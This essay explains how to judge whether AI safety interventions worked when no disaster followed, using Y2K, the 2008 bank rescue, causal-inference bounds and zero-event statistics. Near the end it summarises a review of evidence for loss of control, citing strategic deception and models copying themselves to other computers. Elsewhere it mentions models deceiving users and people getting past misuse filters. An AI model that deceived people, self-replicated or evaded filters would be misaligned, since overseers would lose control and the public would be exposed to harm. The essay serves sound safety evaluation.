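# Judging whether an AI safety intervention worked when the disaster never happened

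## Why the absence of a disaster does not show that a safeguard worked

An AI safety intervention is a step meant to make serious harm from artificial intelligence less likely. For instance, a company may retrain a model so that it stops deceiving its users, or a legislature may require tests before release. Working out whether such a step succeeded is a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with cause and effect. It is difficult because the disaster is absent both when the step prevented it and when nobody needed the step. Engineers and financial regulators faced this difficulty long before AI developers did, and the Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is probably the most familiar case.

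### The Year 2000 problem

From the 1960s on, programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1998 became 98. Such software would read 2000 as 1900. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Martyn Thomas (2017) describes a British supermarket that rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as one in 1900. By the late 1990s, the worry had spread to banks and payroll offices, which relied on date calculations throughout their work. Much industrial equipment also contained embedded chips, small processors that might or might not track the date. Planners feared that thousands of systems would fail simultaneously when 2000 began and cause other systems to fail.

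John Koskinen, the White House coordinator for Y2K, said in an interview that if nothing had been done, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, and telephone and some power systems would have degraded over time (Office of International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). The US Commerce Department's Economics and Statistics Administration was less pessimistic and expected no lasting effect on GDP, but its economists were writing in late 1999, when the repairs were far along.

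Nobody knows exactly what those repairs cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) estimates about $100 billion for the United States. Koskinen thought the worldwide cost was close to $200 billion, while other estimates reached $500 billion.

When the date changed to 2000, the power stayed on, but some systems failed. Thomas lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries, a stopped pumping station that cut off oil to Istanbul, and a British hospital program that gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results because it miscalculated their ages. Safeguards can also do damage: the Pentagon lost its satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched Y2K repair. But most failures were minor. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Stuart Umpleby, 2001) reports that managers at a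 conference that January rated 80 per cent of failures as insignificant and 4 per cent as significant interruptions of service.

Even the claim that nothing happened is somewhat unreliable. Companies had no reason to publicize their Y2K failures. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of those countries.

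People who lived through Y2K still disagree about why so little went wrong. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin credits an enormous amount of invisible work, while the astronomer Clifford Stoll calls the whole affair "much ado about nothing".

The Australian economist John Quiggin makes the most careful sceptical case in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He accepts that the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted, because those who spent little fared about as well as those who spent a lot. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only one Italian in five thought the problem serious. Many of America's 23 million small businesses were also unprepared, and they reopened in January 2000 with little trouble. Quiggin also points out that many organisations began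 their 2000 financial year during 1999, so date faults should have started to appear then. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 per cent of all failures to occur in 1999. Since no critical system reportedly failed that year, he argues, the best forecast for 2000 was also no critical failures, and most organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy did benefit from them. Umpleby writes that when the Italian coordinator began ringing the key utilities, they told him the work was already done. Multinational companies had been helping their Italian suppliers for some time, apparently without anyone telling the government. Software makers also sent patches to customers everywhere. The Conversation makes this point about South Korea and Russia, which also did little and escaped disaster. Countries that started late could also use what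 others had learned. American engineers spent about a year finding out that lifts did not have a Y2K problem, after which no one else needed to check. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, records that repairing a line of mainframe code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and only a few cents by the end.

Nor did Italy spend nothing. Thomas repeats the centre's estimates for 1999, which come to about $195 for every telephone line in the United States and $97 in Italy. (Telephone lines stand in for computer systems, which nobody had counted.)

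Economists call this a spillover, an effect of the intervention on those who did not receive it, which makes them unsuitable as a comparison. Quiggin knew the argument and asked why, if Italy could rely on American work, Australia didn't do the same. This is hard to answer as a point about one country's budget, but it doesn't bear on whether the danger was real, since a country can rely on another's repairs only if the other country has made them. Koskinen thought that the big banks needed several years, and that they would never have finished if everyone had waited until early 1999.

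Poorer countries are a harder case for defenders of the Y2K repairs. On the same index of spending, the International Y2K Cooperation Center puts Sweden at $318 and Bulgaria at $2, a gap of more than a hundredfold even after adjusting for the number of systems. The centre says such countries depended less on computers and started later, when the tools were cheap. That may well be right, but one would expect a body whose job was to coordinate the repairs to say so.

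Better evidence comes from tests in which people set their clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, Thomas reports, the security system would let nobody in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, its computers shut the reactor down. These tests come close to showing what an unrepaired system would have done, and arguments about Italy cannot discount them. But testing also gave evidence that date faults were rarer than feared. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found faults in about three. In early 1999 analysts were still projecting failure rates of 2 to 3 per cent for embedded chips. By the end of that year, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, testing had lowered the forecast to 0.001 per cent.

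The fear about banks and payrolls looks sound, but the fear about machines in general looks mostly mistaken. Nobody properly weighed the costs against the benefits. Quiggin found that Australia had accounted for an estimated A$12 billion of spending in a 17-page report that made no attempt to compare the two.

### Three explanations for a quiet outcome

When a disaster doesn't happen, there are three possible explanations: the danger was not real, it was real and the safeguard worked, or it was real and the safeguard did nothing, but the disaster was avoided by luck.

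All of these explanations probably applied to Y2K, in different systems. Lifts were never in danger, whereas large banks were until their programmers fixed the code. Other firms had vulnerable systems and left them alone, and The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) calls them "plain lucky" in its headline. People tend to forget luck, I suspect because it gives no credit to either the sceptics or the engineers. Yet if a disaster has a one-in-five chance of happening in any year, four years in five will pass without one on average, whether or not someone has installed a useless safeguard.

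The three possible explanations call for different decisions. If the danger was never real, the safeguard's owner can drop it and save the money. If the safeguard worked, it should stay. If the danger was real and only luck prevented a disaster, someone needs to replace the safeguard before one happens.

When money is spent on preventing a disaster and none happens, people tend to remember the warnings as exaggerated. This is known as the preparedness paradox, in which good preparation destroys the evidence that it was needed. The historian Zachary Loeb, in a 2024 interview on the radio station WEKU, said of Y2K that when you do what needs doing, people often remember it as a joke.

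However, the paradox does not justify claiming credit whenever nothing goes wrong. Quiggin noticed that people who recommended comprehensive repairs before 2000 took almost no personal risk, because they could credit the repairs if January passed without serious failures. Those who advised waiting risked being blamed for any serious failure. A claim of success is weak evidence if people could make it after any outcome except a catastrophe.

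### The outcome that nobody sees

Statisticians have a compact way of writing all this down, called potential outcomes. Take a single case, which might be one bank in one month or one AI model in one year. It has an outcome with the intervention, $Y(1)$, and an outcome without it, $Y(0)$. Score a disaster as 1 and no disaster as 0. The treatment effect is the difference between the two:

$$\tau = Y(1) - Y(0)$$

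A safeguard has an effect of $0 - 1 = -1$ if it averted a disaster and $0 - 0 = 0$ if the danger was imaginary. In both cases the observer sees $Y(1) = 0$ but never sees the second term, the counterfactual outcome without the safeguard. Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this inability to observe both outcomes the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Collecting more detail about the case does not solve it, because even a perfect log of every computer on 1 January 2000 would record only what happened after the Y2K repairs.

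When a safeguard is useless and disaster is avoided by luck, $Y(1) = 0$ and $Y(0) = 0$, just as they are for a safeguard against a danger that was never real. The two cases differ in how likely disaster was beforehand. Let $p_0$ be the probability of disaster without the safeguard and $p_1$ the probability with it. If the danger was unreal, $p_0$ was close to zero. If the safeguard was useless and disaster was avoided by luck, $p_0$ and $p_1$ were about equal and neither was small. If the safeguard worked, $p_1$ was well below $p_0$. Real cases can fall in between, since a filter that cuts a risk from 20 per cent to 10 helps but still leaves the outcome partly to luck.

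An evaluator can look for a stand-in for $Y(0)$, but every stand-in requires an assumption. Using Italy requires assuming that American repairs did not change what happened in Italy, which is false. Using a clock test requires assuming that one plant failing on its own in 1997 resembles thousands of systems failing together, which no one could check. Holland's statistical solution is to compare averages over many treated and untreated cases instead of looking for the effect in a single case. This works well for a drug but helps less when the feared event would happen once, to everybody.

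### The bank rescue of 2008

Economists have closely studied one such event, the American bank rescue of 2008. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, two measures of financial stress rose sharply (Lawson and Kulam 2021, *US Capital Purchase Program*). One was the price of credit default swaps (CDS), which insure against a borrower's default, on large banks. The other was the gap between the interest rate on three-month loans among banks and the expected overnight rate.

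The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had been running emergency lending facilities since December 2007. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley gained access to them six days after Lehman's failure by becoming bank holding companies, and on 7 October the Fed announced another facility to buy companies' short-term debt. Congress argued over the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund. The House of Representatives rejected it on 29 September, the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 per cent, and Congress passed it on 3 October. On 13 October the Treasury presented a plan to the heads of nine large banks. The next day it said it would put up to $250 billion of TARP money into banks as capital, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, offered to guarantee the banks' new debt.

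The banking system did not collapse, but as with Y2K, the question is whether it would have collapsed without the intervention. Economists have since studied this question with several methods that evaluators of AI safeguards could borrow. So many measures were introduced within a month that even someone who is certain the rescue worked cannot easily say which of them made the difference. Evaluators will face the same problem when an AI developer retrains a model, adds a filter and postpones the launch.

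AI safety interventions are harder to evaluate than bank rescues for two reasons. First, daily market prices reflect traders' estimates of a bank's default risk before and after each announcement, but there is no comparable price for the risk of an engineered pandemic. Second, finance has a record of crises going back well beyond the 1930s, some with prompt rescues and some without. AI developers can study incidents, but they have no past catastrophe that shows what happens when nobody intervenes. A method that struggles with bank rescues is therefore unlikely to do better on AI.

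### The AI interventions to be judged

They fall into four main kinds, each with its own sort of quiet to interpret.

- Training changes alter what a model is inclined to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026, a document that explains how Claude should act and why, and uses it in training.
- Misuse filters are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic has used them since May 2025 to stop people getting help with biological weapons from its stronger models.
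- Release delays keep a model from the public while its developer studies the risks or reduces them. The best-known example is an old one: the developer OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and, for fear of misuse, held back the full version until that November, releasing smaller versions in the meantime.
- Laws bind developers whether or not they agree. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose.

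Suppose a year passes and nobody uses Claude to make a pathogen. The filter may have stopped someone, or perhaps nobody with the skill to make one ever tried, or someone got past the filter and then failed in the laboratory for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

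## How to state the claim: the action, the alternative and the outcome

To check a claim such as "the TARP bank rescue worked", we first have to specify the action, the comparison policy, the outcome and the period. The comparison policy is the specific thing that the government or company would otherwise have done. People who argue about TARP often agree on the facts and disagree because they have a different action, comparison policy, outcome or period in mind.

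Even the action can be hard to define. Congress passed TARP so that the Treasury could buy troubled mortgage assets from banks. Within two weeks the Treasury had switched to buying preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and rank ahead of ordinary shares. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, write that the power to buy shares had entered the law "almost as an afterthought". The Treasury later made special deals with the insurer AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America. A verdict on the law of 3 October may not apply to the share purchases of 14 October, and we can't learn much about the Citigroup deal from a verdict on either.

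### Three alternatives to the same rescue

The people who ran TARP thought it looked very good compared with no rescue at all. The report of the official inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), quotes an interview in which Timothy Geithner, who became Treasury Secretary in 2009, said that none of the biggest banks would have survived if the government had let the crisis run its course. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Fed, thought that all but one of the most important firms under pressure could have failed within a week or two. Both men had a stake in how the rescue was judged. Calomiris and Khan also give the sceptics' reply, that no major financial firm actually failed because of its ties to Lehman, so the talk of Armageddon may have been a gross exaggeration.

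"No rescue" also needs to be defined. Economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi simulated a world with no policy response, while Dean Baker, also an economist, imagined one without TARP but with a much larger stimulus. In *The TARP we needed*, published in The Week, Baker suggests that monthly job losses might have reached 800,000 or 900,000 instead of 700,000, which would be bad but not a depression. Both analyses could be right because they compare the rescue with different alternatives.

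TARP looks worse when compared with a rescue on other terms. Calomiris and Khan would have stopped the rescued banks from paying ordinary dividends and rewarded them for raising private capital. They also describe a guarantee under which the government would have promised Citigroup at least 50 per cent of face value on its risky mortgages. If half of those mortgages had defaulted and each defaulted mortgage had lost half its value, the portfolio would still have been worth 75 per cent of face value, so the guarantee would have cost taxpayers no cash.

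Congress might not have passed this alternative. Calomiris and Khan say that political opposition to open subsidies blocked such proposals in early 2009. If an alternative was politically impossible, it is a poor standard for judging the officials who had to choose that October, though a fair one for judging the political system. According to Brookings (2018), Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had asked for options in February 2008, and the resulting memo, known as "Break the Glass", gave officials four.

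The rescue can also be compared with one a month later. If Bernanke was right about the week or two, waiting until mid-November would have been almost as bad as doing nothing, unless the Fed's loans and the FDIC's guarantee had kept the banks alive in the meantime. The evaluator therefore has to say whether the loans and guarantee would have gone ahead. If the banks could have lasted, the extra month might have allowed a better design. In the theoretical model in *Macroeconomic Dynamics of Assets, Leverage and Trust* (2015), the latest intervention gives the highest long-run return on assets but also a longer crisis. The model shows that the best date depends on which outcome one picks, though its economy is not America in 2008.

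The law that created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) set several goals for the Treasury: restore financial stability, protect home values and savings, promote jobs, maximise taxpayers' returns and stay accountable to the public. In March 2011, the economist Joseph Stiglitz testified that TARP had failed on employment and housing, with two million more foreclosures expected that year (Stiglitz, 2011). Someone who looked only at whether the big banks were still open would have called it a success. The verdict also depends on the period studied, because the benefits of a rescue arrive within weeks and some of its costs take years to appear.

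### Necessity and sufficiency

Even when the action, the alternative and the outcome are specified, "the filter prevented a disaster" can mean two things: that a disaster would have happened without the filter, or that the filter stops such a disaster when one would otherwise happen. In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a separate probability for each meaning, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how narrowly data can bound them.

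The probability of necessity, PN, looks back from a quiet outcome. Given that the safeguard was in place and no disaster happened, how likely is it that one would have happened without the safeguard? As before, $Y = 1$ is a disaster, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes with and without the safeguard:

$$PN = P(Y(0) = 1 \mid \text{safeguard},\ Y = 0)$$

The probability of sufficiency, PS, starts from a disaster that happened with no safeguard in place, and is the probability that the safeguard would have prevented it:

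$$PS = P(Y(1) = 0 \mid \text{no safeguard},\ Y = 1)$$

Each involves a counterfactual outcome, which no data set contains, but data can still limit both. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a worked example. The paper is about simulated online communities, in which language models play the members so that a platform can test moderation rules before imposing them on people. In the example, which uses invented figures, a bot replies to the first uncivil message in a thread. Of 1,000 threads without the bot, 300 escalate to severe harassment, compared with 80 of 1,000 with it.

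The bot kept at least 220 threads from escalating, because escalations fell by that number. The number could be higher, because the bot may also have caused some threads to escalate. At most, it prevented all 300 escalations that would have happened without it and caused all 80 that happened with it. So of the 920 threads that stayed civil with the bot, between 220 and 300 would have escalated without it, which puts PN between 0.24 and 0.33. Of the 300 threads that would have escalated without the bot, it kept between 220 and 300 from doing so, which puts PS between 0.73 and 1.

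With $p_0$ and $p_1$ again as the probabilities of disaster without and with the safeguard, and $p_0$ at least as large as $p_1$, the Tian and Pearl bounds are:

$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{1 - p_1} \le PN \le \frac{\min(p_0,\ 1 - p_1)}{1 - p_1}$$

$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0} \le PS \le \frac{\min(p_0,\ 1 - p_1)}{p_0}$$

If the safeguard never causes the kind of disaster it exists to prevent, an assumption called monotonicity, the lower bounds are the exact answers.

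Goyal and colleagues give only these lower figures. They treat the absence of the bot as the cause and harassment as the effect, so the 0.24 they call sufficiency is the bot's necessity, and the 0.73 they call necessity is the bot's sufficiency. (Swapping both labels always exchanges necessity and sufficiency, which is why *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) derives the bounds for one from the bounds for the other.) Goyal and colleagues tell a platform designer who asks whether the bot will work reliably to look at PS, which is 0.24 in their example, but that designer needs the 0.73 figure.

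Their larger point still holds despite the confusion. A moderator or lawyer investigating one incident wants to know whether a particular cause was necessary, while a designer choosing a policy wants to know whether it will be sufficient. They also note that the answer depends on how severe the outcome must be to count, since a bot may matter a great deal for severe harassment and hardly at all for ordinary rudeness. They acknowledge that the numbers describe the simulator and apply to a real platform only if its rates of harassment with and without the bot are similar to the simulator's.

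They accept that monotonicity can fail, for instance when people find the bot patronising. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows why that should worry an evaluator. In its example, half the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Either way 80 per cent survive, but the second treatment kills ten people in every hundred who would have lived without it. It also has the higher PS, 0.8 against 0.6. The paper measures harm against a stated default, such as a placebo or standard care, so its method also requires choosing a comparison policy first.

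For rare catastrophes, the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) can be very different. Suppose a filter is perfect and the risk without it is 1 per cent a year. After a year without a catastrophe, PN is 1 per cent and PS is 100 per cent. The claim that the filter saved us that year is almost certainly wrong, but switching it off for that reason would be a worse mistake, because the 1 per cent annual risk would return.

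The bounds above assume that the cases with and without the safeguard were otherwise alike. A randomised experiment meets this assumption, but real users choose for themselves. Tian and Pearl show, again with invented figures, that combining an experiment with a field record can establish more than using either alone. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given a drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 without it, which suggests that the drug caused about one in eight of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and 2 die, while 1,000 avoid it and 28 die. The trial's results imply that 28 of these 2,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. Since 28 died without taking it, the 2 who died after taking it would both have lived without it, so the drug's PN is 1. AI developers can collect both kinds of data, from tests with a safeguard switched off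 and from records of real use.

Tian and Pearl also warn that their method needs conditions to stay the same between the observation and the decision, which is more plausible for patients than for economies. AI misuse is probably more like an economy, because attackers change their methods. They also consider PN and PS too crude for causes that work through several stages. Knowing some of those stages helps, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses whatever part of the causal structure is known to narrow the bounds.

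### Two safeguards when one would have been enough

Calomiris and Khan think it is "difficult, if not impossible" to isolate the effect of TARP's capital from the effects of the FDIC's guarantee and the Fed's loans. Better data might not solve this, because overlapping safeguards may not have separate effects.

Suppose that either the capital or the guarantee alone would have saved the banks. Write $Y(a, b)$ for the outcome, where $a$ is 1 if the banks get the capital and $b$ is 1 if they get the guarantee:

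$$Y(1,1) = Y(1,0) = Y(0,1) = 0, \qquad Y(0,0) = 1$$

Removing either the capital or the guarantee changes nothing while the other remains, so each has an effect of 0 and a PN of 0. Removing both causes the collapse, so the pair has an effect of $-1$. A minister who received two accurate reports, each showing that one measure was unnecessary, could abolish both and cause the banks to collapse. Adding the separate effects understates the joint effect in this case, but overstates it when the banks need both measures. Each measure then has an effect of $-1$, and the sum counts two collapses averted when there was only one to avert.

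The evaluator should claim that the two interventions together prevented the collapse, compared with having neither. For each intervention, the evaluator should also report its effect with the other in place and its effect without the other. This is clumsier than giving each half the credit, but splitting the credit doesn't help someone decide what to cut. Once one intervention is gone, the earlier finding that the other was unnecessary no longer applies.

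A safeguard's effect often depends on which other safeguards are in place. Suppose a model's training lets through 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and so does a separate filter. If the two fail independently, only 1 per cent of requests get past both, and removing either one raises that to 10 per cent. But if the same requests defeat both, 10 per cent get through, and removing either one changes nothing. To find out which is true, a developer has to test all four combinations of the two safeguards. Ten safeguards make 1,024 combinations, so the developer has to choose which ones to test.

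### Whether it was worth it

A safeguard can prevent a disaster and still be a bad bargain. The Treasury expected to make about $16 billion on the $205 billion it put into banks through TARP's main share-buying scheme, but it still subsidised the banks, because it invested on terms that no private investor would have accepted. Calomiris and Khan note that three weeks earlier, Warren Buffett's company had bought preferred shares in Goldman Sachs with a 10 per cent dividend and received warrants, rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price, worth 100 per cent of its investment. The Treasury accepted a 5 per cent dividend and warrants worth 15 per cent. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) blamed much of the subsidy on the decision to treat every large bank as equally healthy. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at $64 billion on the first $247 billion.

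Flanagan and Purnanandam (2020), in *Did Banks Pay Fair Returns to Taxpayers*, studied twenty of the largest recipients of Treasury money. Each already had preferred shares on the market that ranked equally with the Treasury's, so they compared the returns on the two for the same bank over the same dates. Taxpayers earned 11 per cent a year, while the existing shares returned 39 per cent. The Treasury earned less than the existing shareholders at nineteen of the twenty banks.

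This is good evidence of a subsidy but weaker evidence of waste. Flanagan and Purnanandam say that they leave out the benefits. Part of the 39 per cent came from the recovery in bank shares, which the rescue may have helped cause. A subsidy is also a transfer, so the banks' investors gained what taxpayers lost. Calomiris and Khan regard subsidy as the essence of any rescue and would have accepted a larger one if it had attracted private capital.

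They are more worried about a cost that nobody recorded. When Citigroup stayed weak, the Treasury swapped its preferred shares in the bank for ordinary shares, which take losses first. They argue that the biggest banks in effect had a free put option, a right to sell new shares to the government whenever they got into trouble. Such protection creates moral hazard, because people take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. In Chicago Booth's *Paulson's Gift*, the economist Luigi Zingales says that the plan's results strengthened the perception that banks are too big to fail. A more successful rescue may therefore create more moral hazard.

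Calomiris and Khan also count corruption and perceived unfairness as real social harms of TARP, though they admit that nobody knows how to quantify them. They cite Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura, who found that a bank with a director from the Treasury or a banking regulator was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be approved for TARP money. Politically connected recipients then did worse than the others.

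AI safeguards have similar drawbacks, which are just as easy to leave out of an evaluation. The most visible is delay. As a precaution, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months, even from harmless users. Risk can also move elsewhere. If Claude refuses someone, that person may turn to a model that anyone can download and run without a filter. Anthropic's misuse figures would then improve, but the world would be no safer. An evaluator who cares about pandemics should therefore count misuse across all models. False confidence is the closest parallel to moral hazard, because a developer that trusts its filter may release a more dangerous model than it would have without one.

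### What to record in advance

Calomiris and Khan conclude that governments should design bank rescues before the next crisis, when there is time to think. Governments should also plan in advance how to evaluate a rescue, starting by writing down the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Otherwise, critics and defenders will each invent their own comparison policy later.

The next step is to write two dated forecasts, one with the action and one without it. For example, a developer might predict on 1 March that by 1 September, hired testers will get usable weapons advice in at most 2 of 100 attempts with the new filter and in about 20 without it. The testers' results with the filter will show whether the first forecast was right. Checking the second requires a copy of the model without the filter, or users who receive the filter later than others. Quiggin found Gartner's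 Y2K forecast for 1999 useful because it had a date and a number and could turn out wrong.

The developer can't judge a biological-weapons filter by waiting for a pandemic, so it also has to choose proxy outcomes, such as the testers' success rate. It has to choose them in advance, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick whichever ones improved.

An analysis plan sets out the calculations in advance. A draft of *Paulson's Gift* (Veronesi and Zingales, 2008), dated 3 November 2008, estimated that the US bank rescue had raised the value of banks' financial claims by $133 billion at a cost to taxpayers of $112 to $135 billion, "creating no value". Calomiris and Khan report that a later version found a net gain of $86 to $109 billion from the same announcement. Economists often have good reasons to revise a draft, but a plan written before the first calculation would have let readers see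 which choices changed after the results were known.

A developer should keep logs of the requests its filter blocked, a sample of those it let through, and the exact dates on which each safeguard changed. It should also record outages carefully, because an hour when the filter was down by mistake allows a comparison that nobody would have agreed to set up deliberately. The developer should also store a working copy of the model and of each safeguard. Without these copies, nobody can later test the combination that was in use on a given day.

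## What an event-free record can show

After an event-free year, an evaluator should use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the three explanations. The evaluator multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of an event-free year if that explanation is true. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the new probabilities, which add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger isn't real, a 25 per cent chance that it is real and the safeguard works, and a 25 per cent chance that it is real and the safeguard fails. A working safeguard prevents every disaster, while a failed one allows a disaster in 30 per cent of years. A year then passes without a disaster.

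| Explanation | Before | Chance of a quiet year | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real danger | 50% | 100% | 0.500 | 54% |
| Real danger, safeguard works | 25% | 100% | 0.250 | 27% |
| Real danger, safeguard fails | 25% | 70% | 0.175 | 19% |

The safeguard's owner can truthfully say that the quiet year made success more likely. But it made "no real danger" more likely in the same proportion, so that explanation is still twice as probable as success. Write $W$ for "the safeguard worked", $N$ for "not needed" and $E$ for the quiet outcome:

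$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

If a working safeguard prevents every disaster, a quiet year is just as likely with a working safeguard as with no danger at all, so quiet years cannot change the relative odds of those two explanations. After ten quiet years, the probability that the safeguard failed is down to about 1 per cent, and the other two explanations are at 66 and 33 per cent. Another thousand quiet years would leave them at two-thirds and one-third. If a working safeguard is imperfect, each quiet year counts slightly against it relative to the no-danger explanation, because only the absence of danger guarantees a quiet year.

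A record with no disasters is consistent both with a safeguard that worked and with one that was not needed. People who disagreed about Y2K in 1999 could therefore still disagree after an uneventful January 2000. To tell the two explanations apart, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as a test with the safeguard switched off.

An event-free record is more useful to someone who already knows that the danger is real. Without the first row of the table, the probability that the safeguard works rises from 50 to 59 per cent. But the size of the change depends heavily on the assumed 30 per cent. If a failed safeguard led to disaster in only 1 per cent of years, ten quiet years would lower the probability of failure in the full table from 25 to 23 per cent.

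The probability of necessity, which is the chance that the safeguard averted a disaster that year, also differs from the 27 per cent. If the chance of a disaster without any safeguard is also 30 per cent a year, the probability of necessity is 30 per cent of 27 per cent, or about 8 per cent.

### The rule of three

In the 1990s, some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication absent from a series can still happen. As a quick rule, if it hasn't occurred in $n$ operations, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$.

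The rule follows from the chance of a run of luck. If each trial carries a risk $p$ and the trials are independent, $n$ of them pass without an event with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest risk that the record doesn't rule out:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to $-3$. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut for more than 30 trials, because its estimate is a little too high for shorter records. For ten quiet years it gives 30 per cent, while the exact formula gives 26. So a decade without a disaster rules out only annual risks above about 26 per cent. Ruling out a risk of 1 per cent a year takes 299 quiet years, and 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

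The 26 per cent figure means that a yearly risk of that size would produce ten quiet years only one time in twenty. It is not an estimate of the risk, which may be zero. It also does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the risk is lower, because that probability would depend on the evaluator's prior. The figure applies only to $p_1$, the risk with the safeguard in place, and leaves $p_0$ unknown.

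*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions when a trial reports no harmful events: how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed for how long. The first question matters a lot for some AI harms. Everyone would notice a pandemic, but users don't complain about a deception they haven't noticed. If monitoring catches only half the events, 299 trials with no recorded events rule out risks above about 2 per cent instead of 1.

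A long enough record without an event can still show that its risk is low. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed to put an upper bound on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids. If the risk is a constant $\mu$ per year, the probability of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 would give humanity about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so they treat any higher risk as practically impossible. They think the annual risk is likely below 1 in 87,000.

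Their method assumes that the risk has stayed constant or fallen. They say it gives no similar guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced, such as biological warfare.

### Why past months of AI use are not repeated trials

A developer can't treat each month as another trial of the same risk, because capability, use and exposure all change too quickly. The simplest change is in how much the model is used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates a model's expected number of safety failures by multiplying its failure rate per request by the number of requests. At the same failure rate, a month with ten times as many requests will have ten times as many failures on average.

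Counting requests instead of months helps less than it might seem to. Suppose a model answers a billion requests in a month without a disaster. The rule of three puts the risk at no more than 3 in a billion per request, but at that upper limit, the next billion requests would still produce three disasters on average.

The requests change as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that deployment can bring users, tasks and tools that were absent when the developer tested the model. Even requests that look familiar may need different answers than before. A safeguard may still work well under the new conditions, so the paper doesn't conclude that old evidence is worthless, but someone has to check. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026), which uses a robot controller as a case study, states the zero-failure bound only for independent episodes drawn from the conditions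 in which the system will operate. AI misuse can also break the independence condition, because once one person finds a way past a filter, thousands of others can copy it.

Growing capability weakens the record as evidence more than anything else does. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that when a risk varies over time, a record of survival limits only its average over the period. Suppose the underlying rate of disaster has doubled every year for ten years and nothing has happened. At the same 95 per cent level, the record is still consistent with a risk as high as 78 per cent in the tenth year and 95 per cent in the eleventh. The early years add almost no evidence because the risk was so low then.

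A developer may also have a clean record because few people used the system or because its operators were careful. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, adds incomplete reporting and chance as possible reasons. It recommends reading field records together with the amount of exposure and what the monitoring is known to cover, and recording near misses as well as accidents. A report of no incidents therefore means little unless it also gives the number of users, what they could do with the model and which version they had.

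In their October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reject the argument that safety researchers have plenty of time because nobody has demonstrated a catastrophe from AI. They use "loss of control" to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. They graded 19 studies of eight properties that might lead to it, including strategic deception and a model's ability to copy itself to other computers without help. They asked whether each study measured the property it was supposed to measure, covered all of it, and produced a result that would carry over to real use.

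They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence that they stress is not a probability. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use. For the most dangerous properties this may never improve, because no responsible laboratory would let a model spread across the internet to see whether it could. That restraint is part of the reason nobody has demonstrated a catastrophe.

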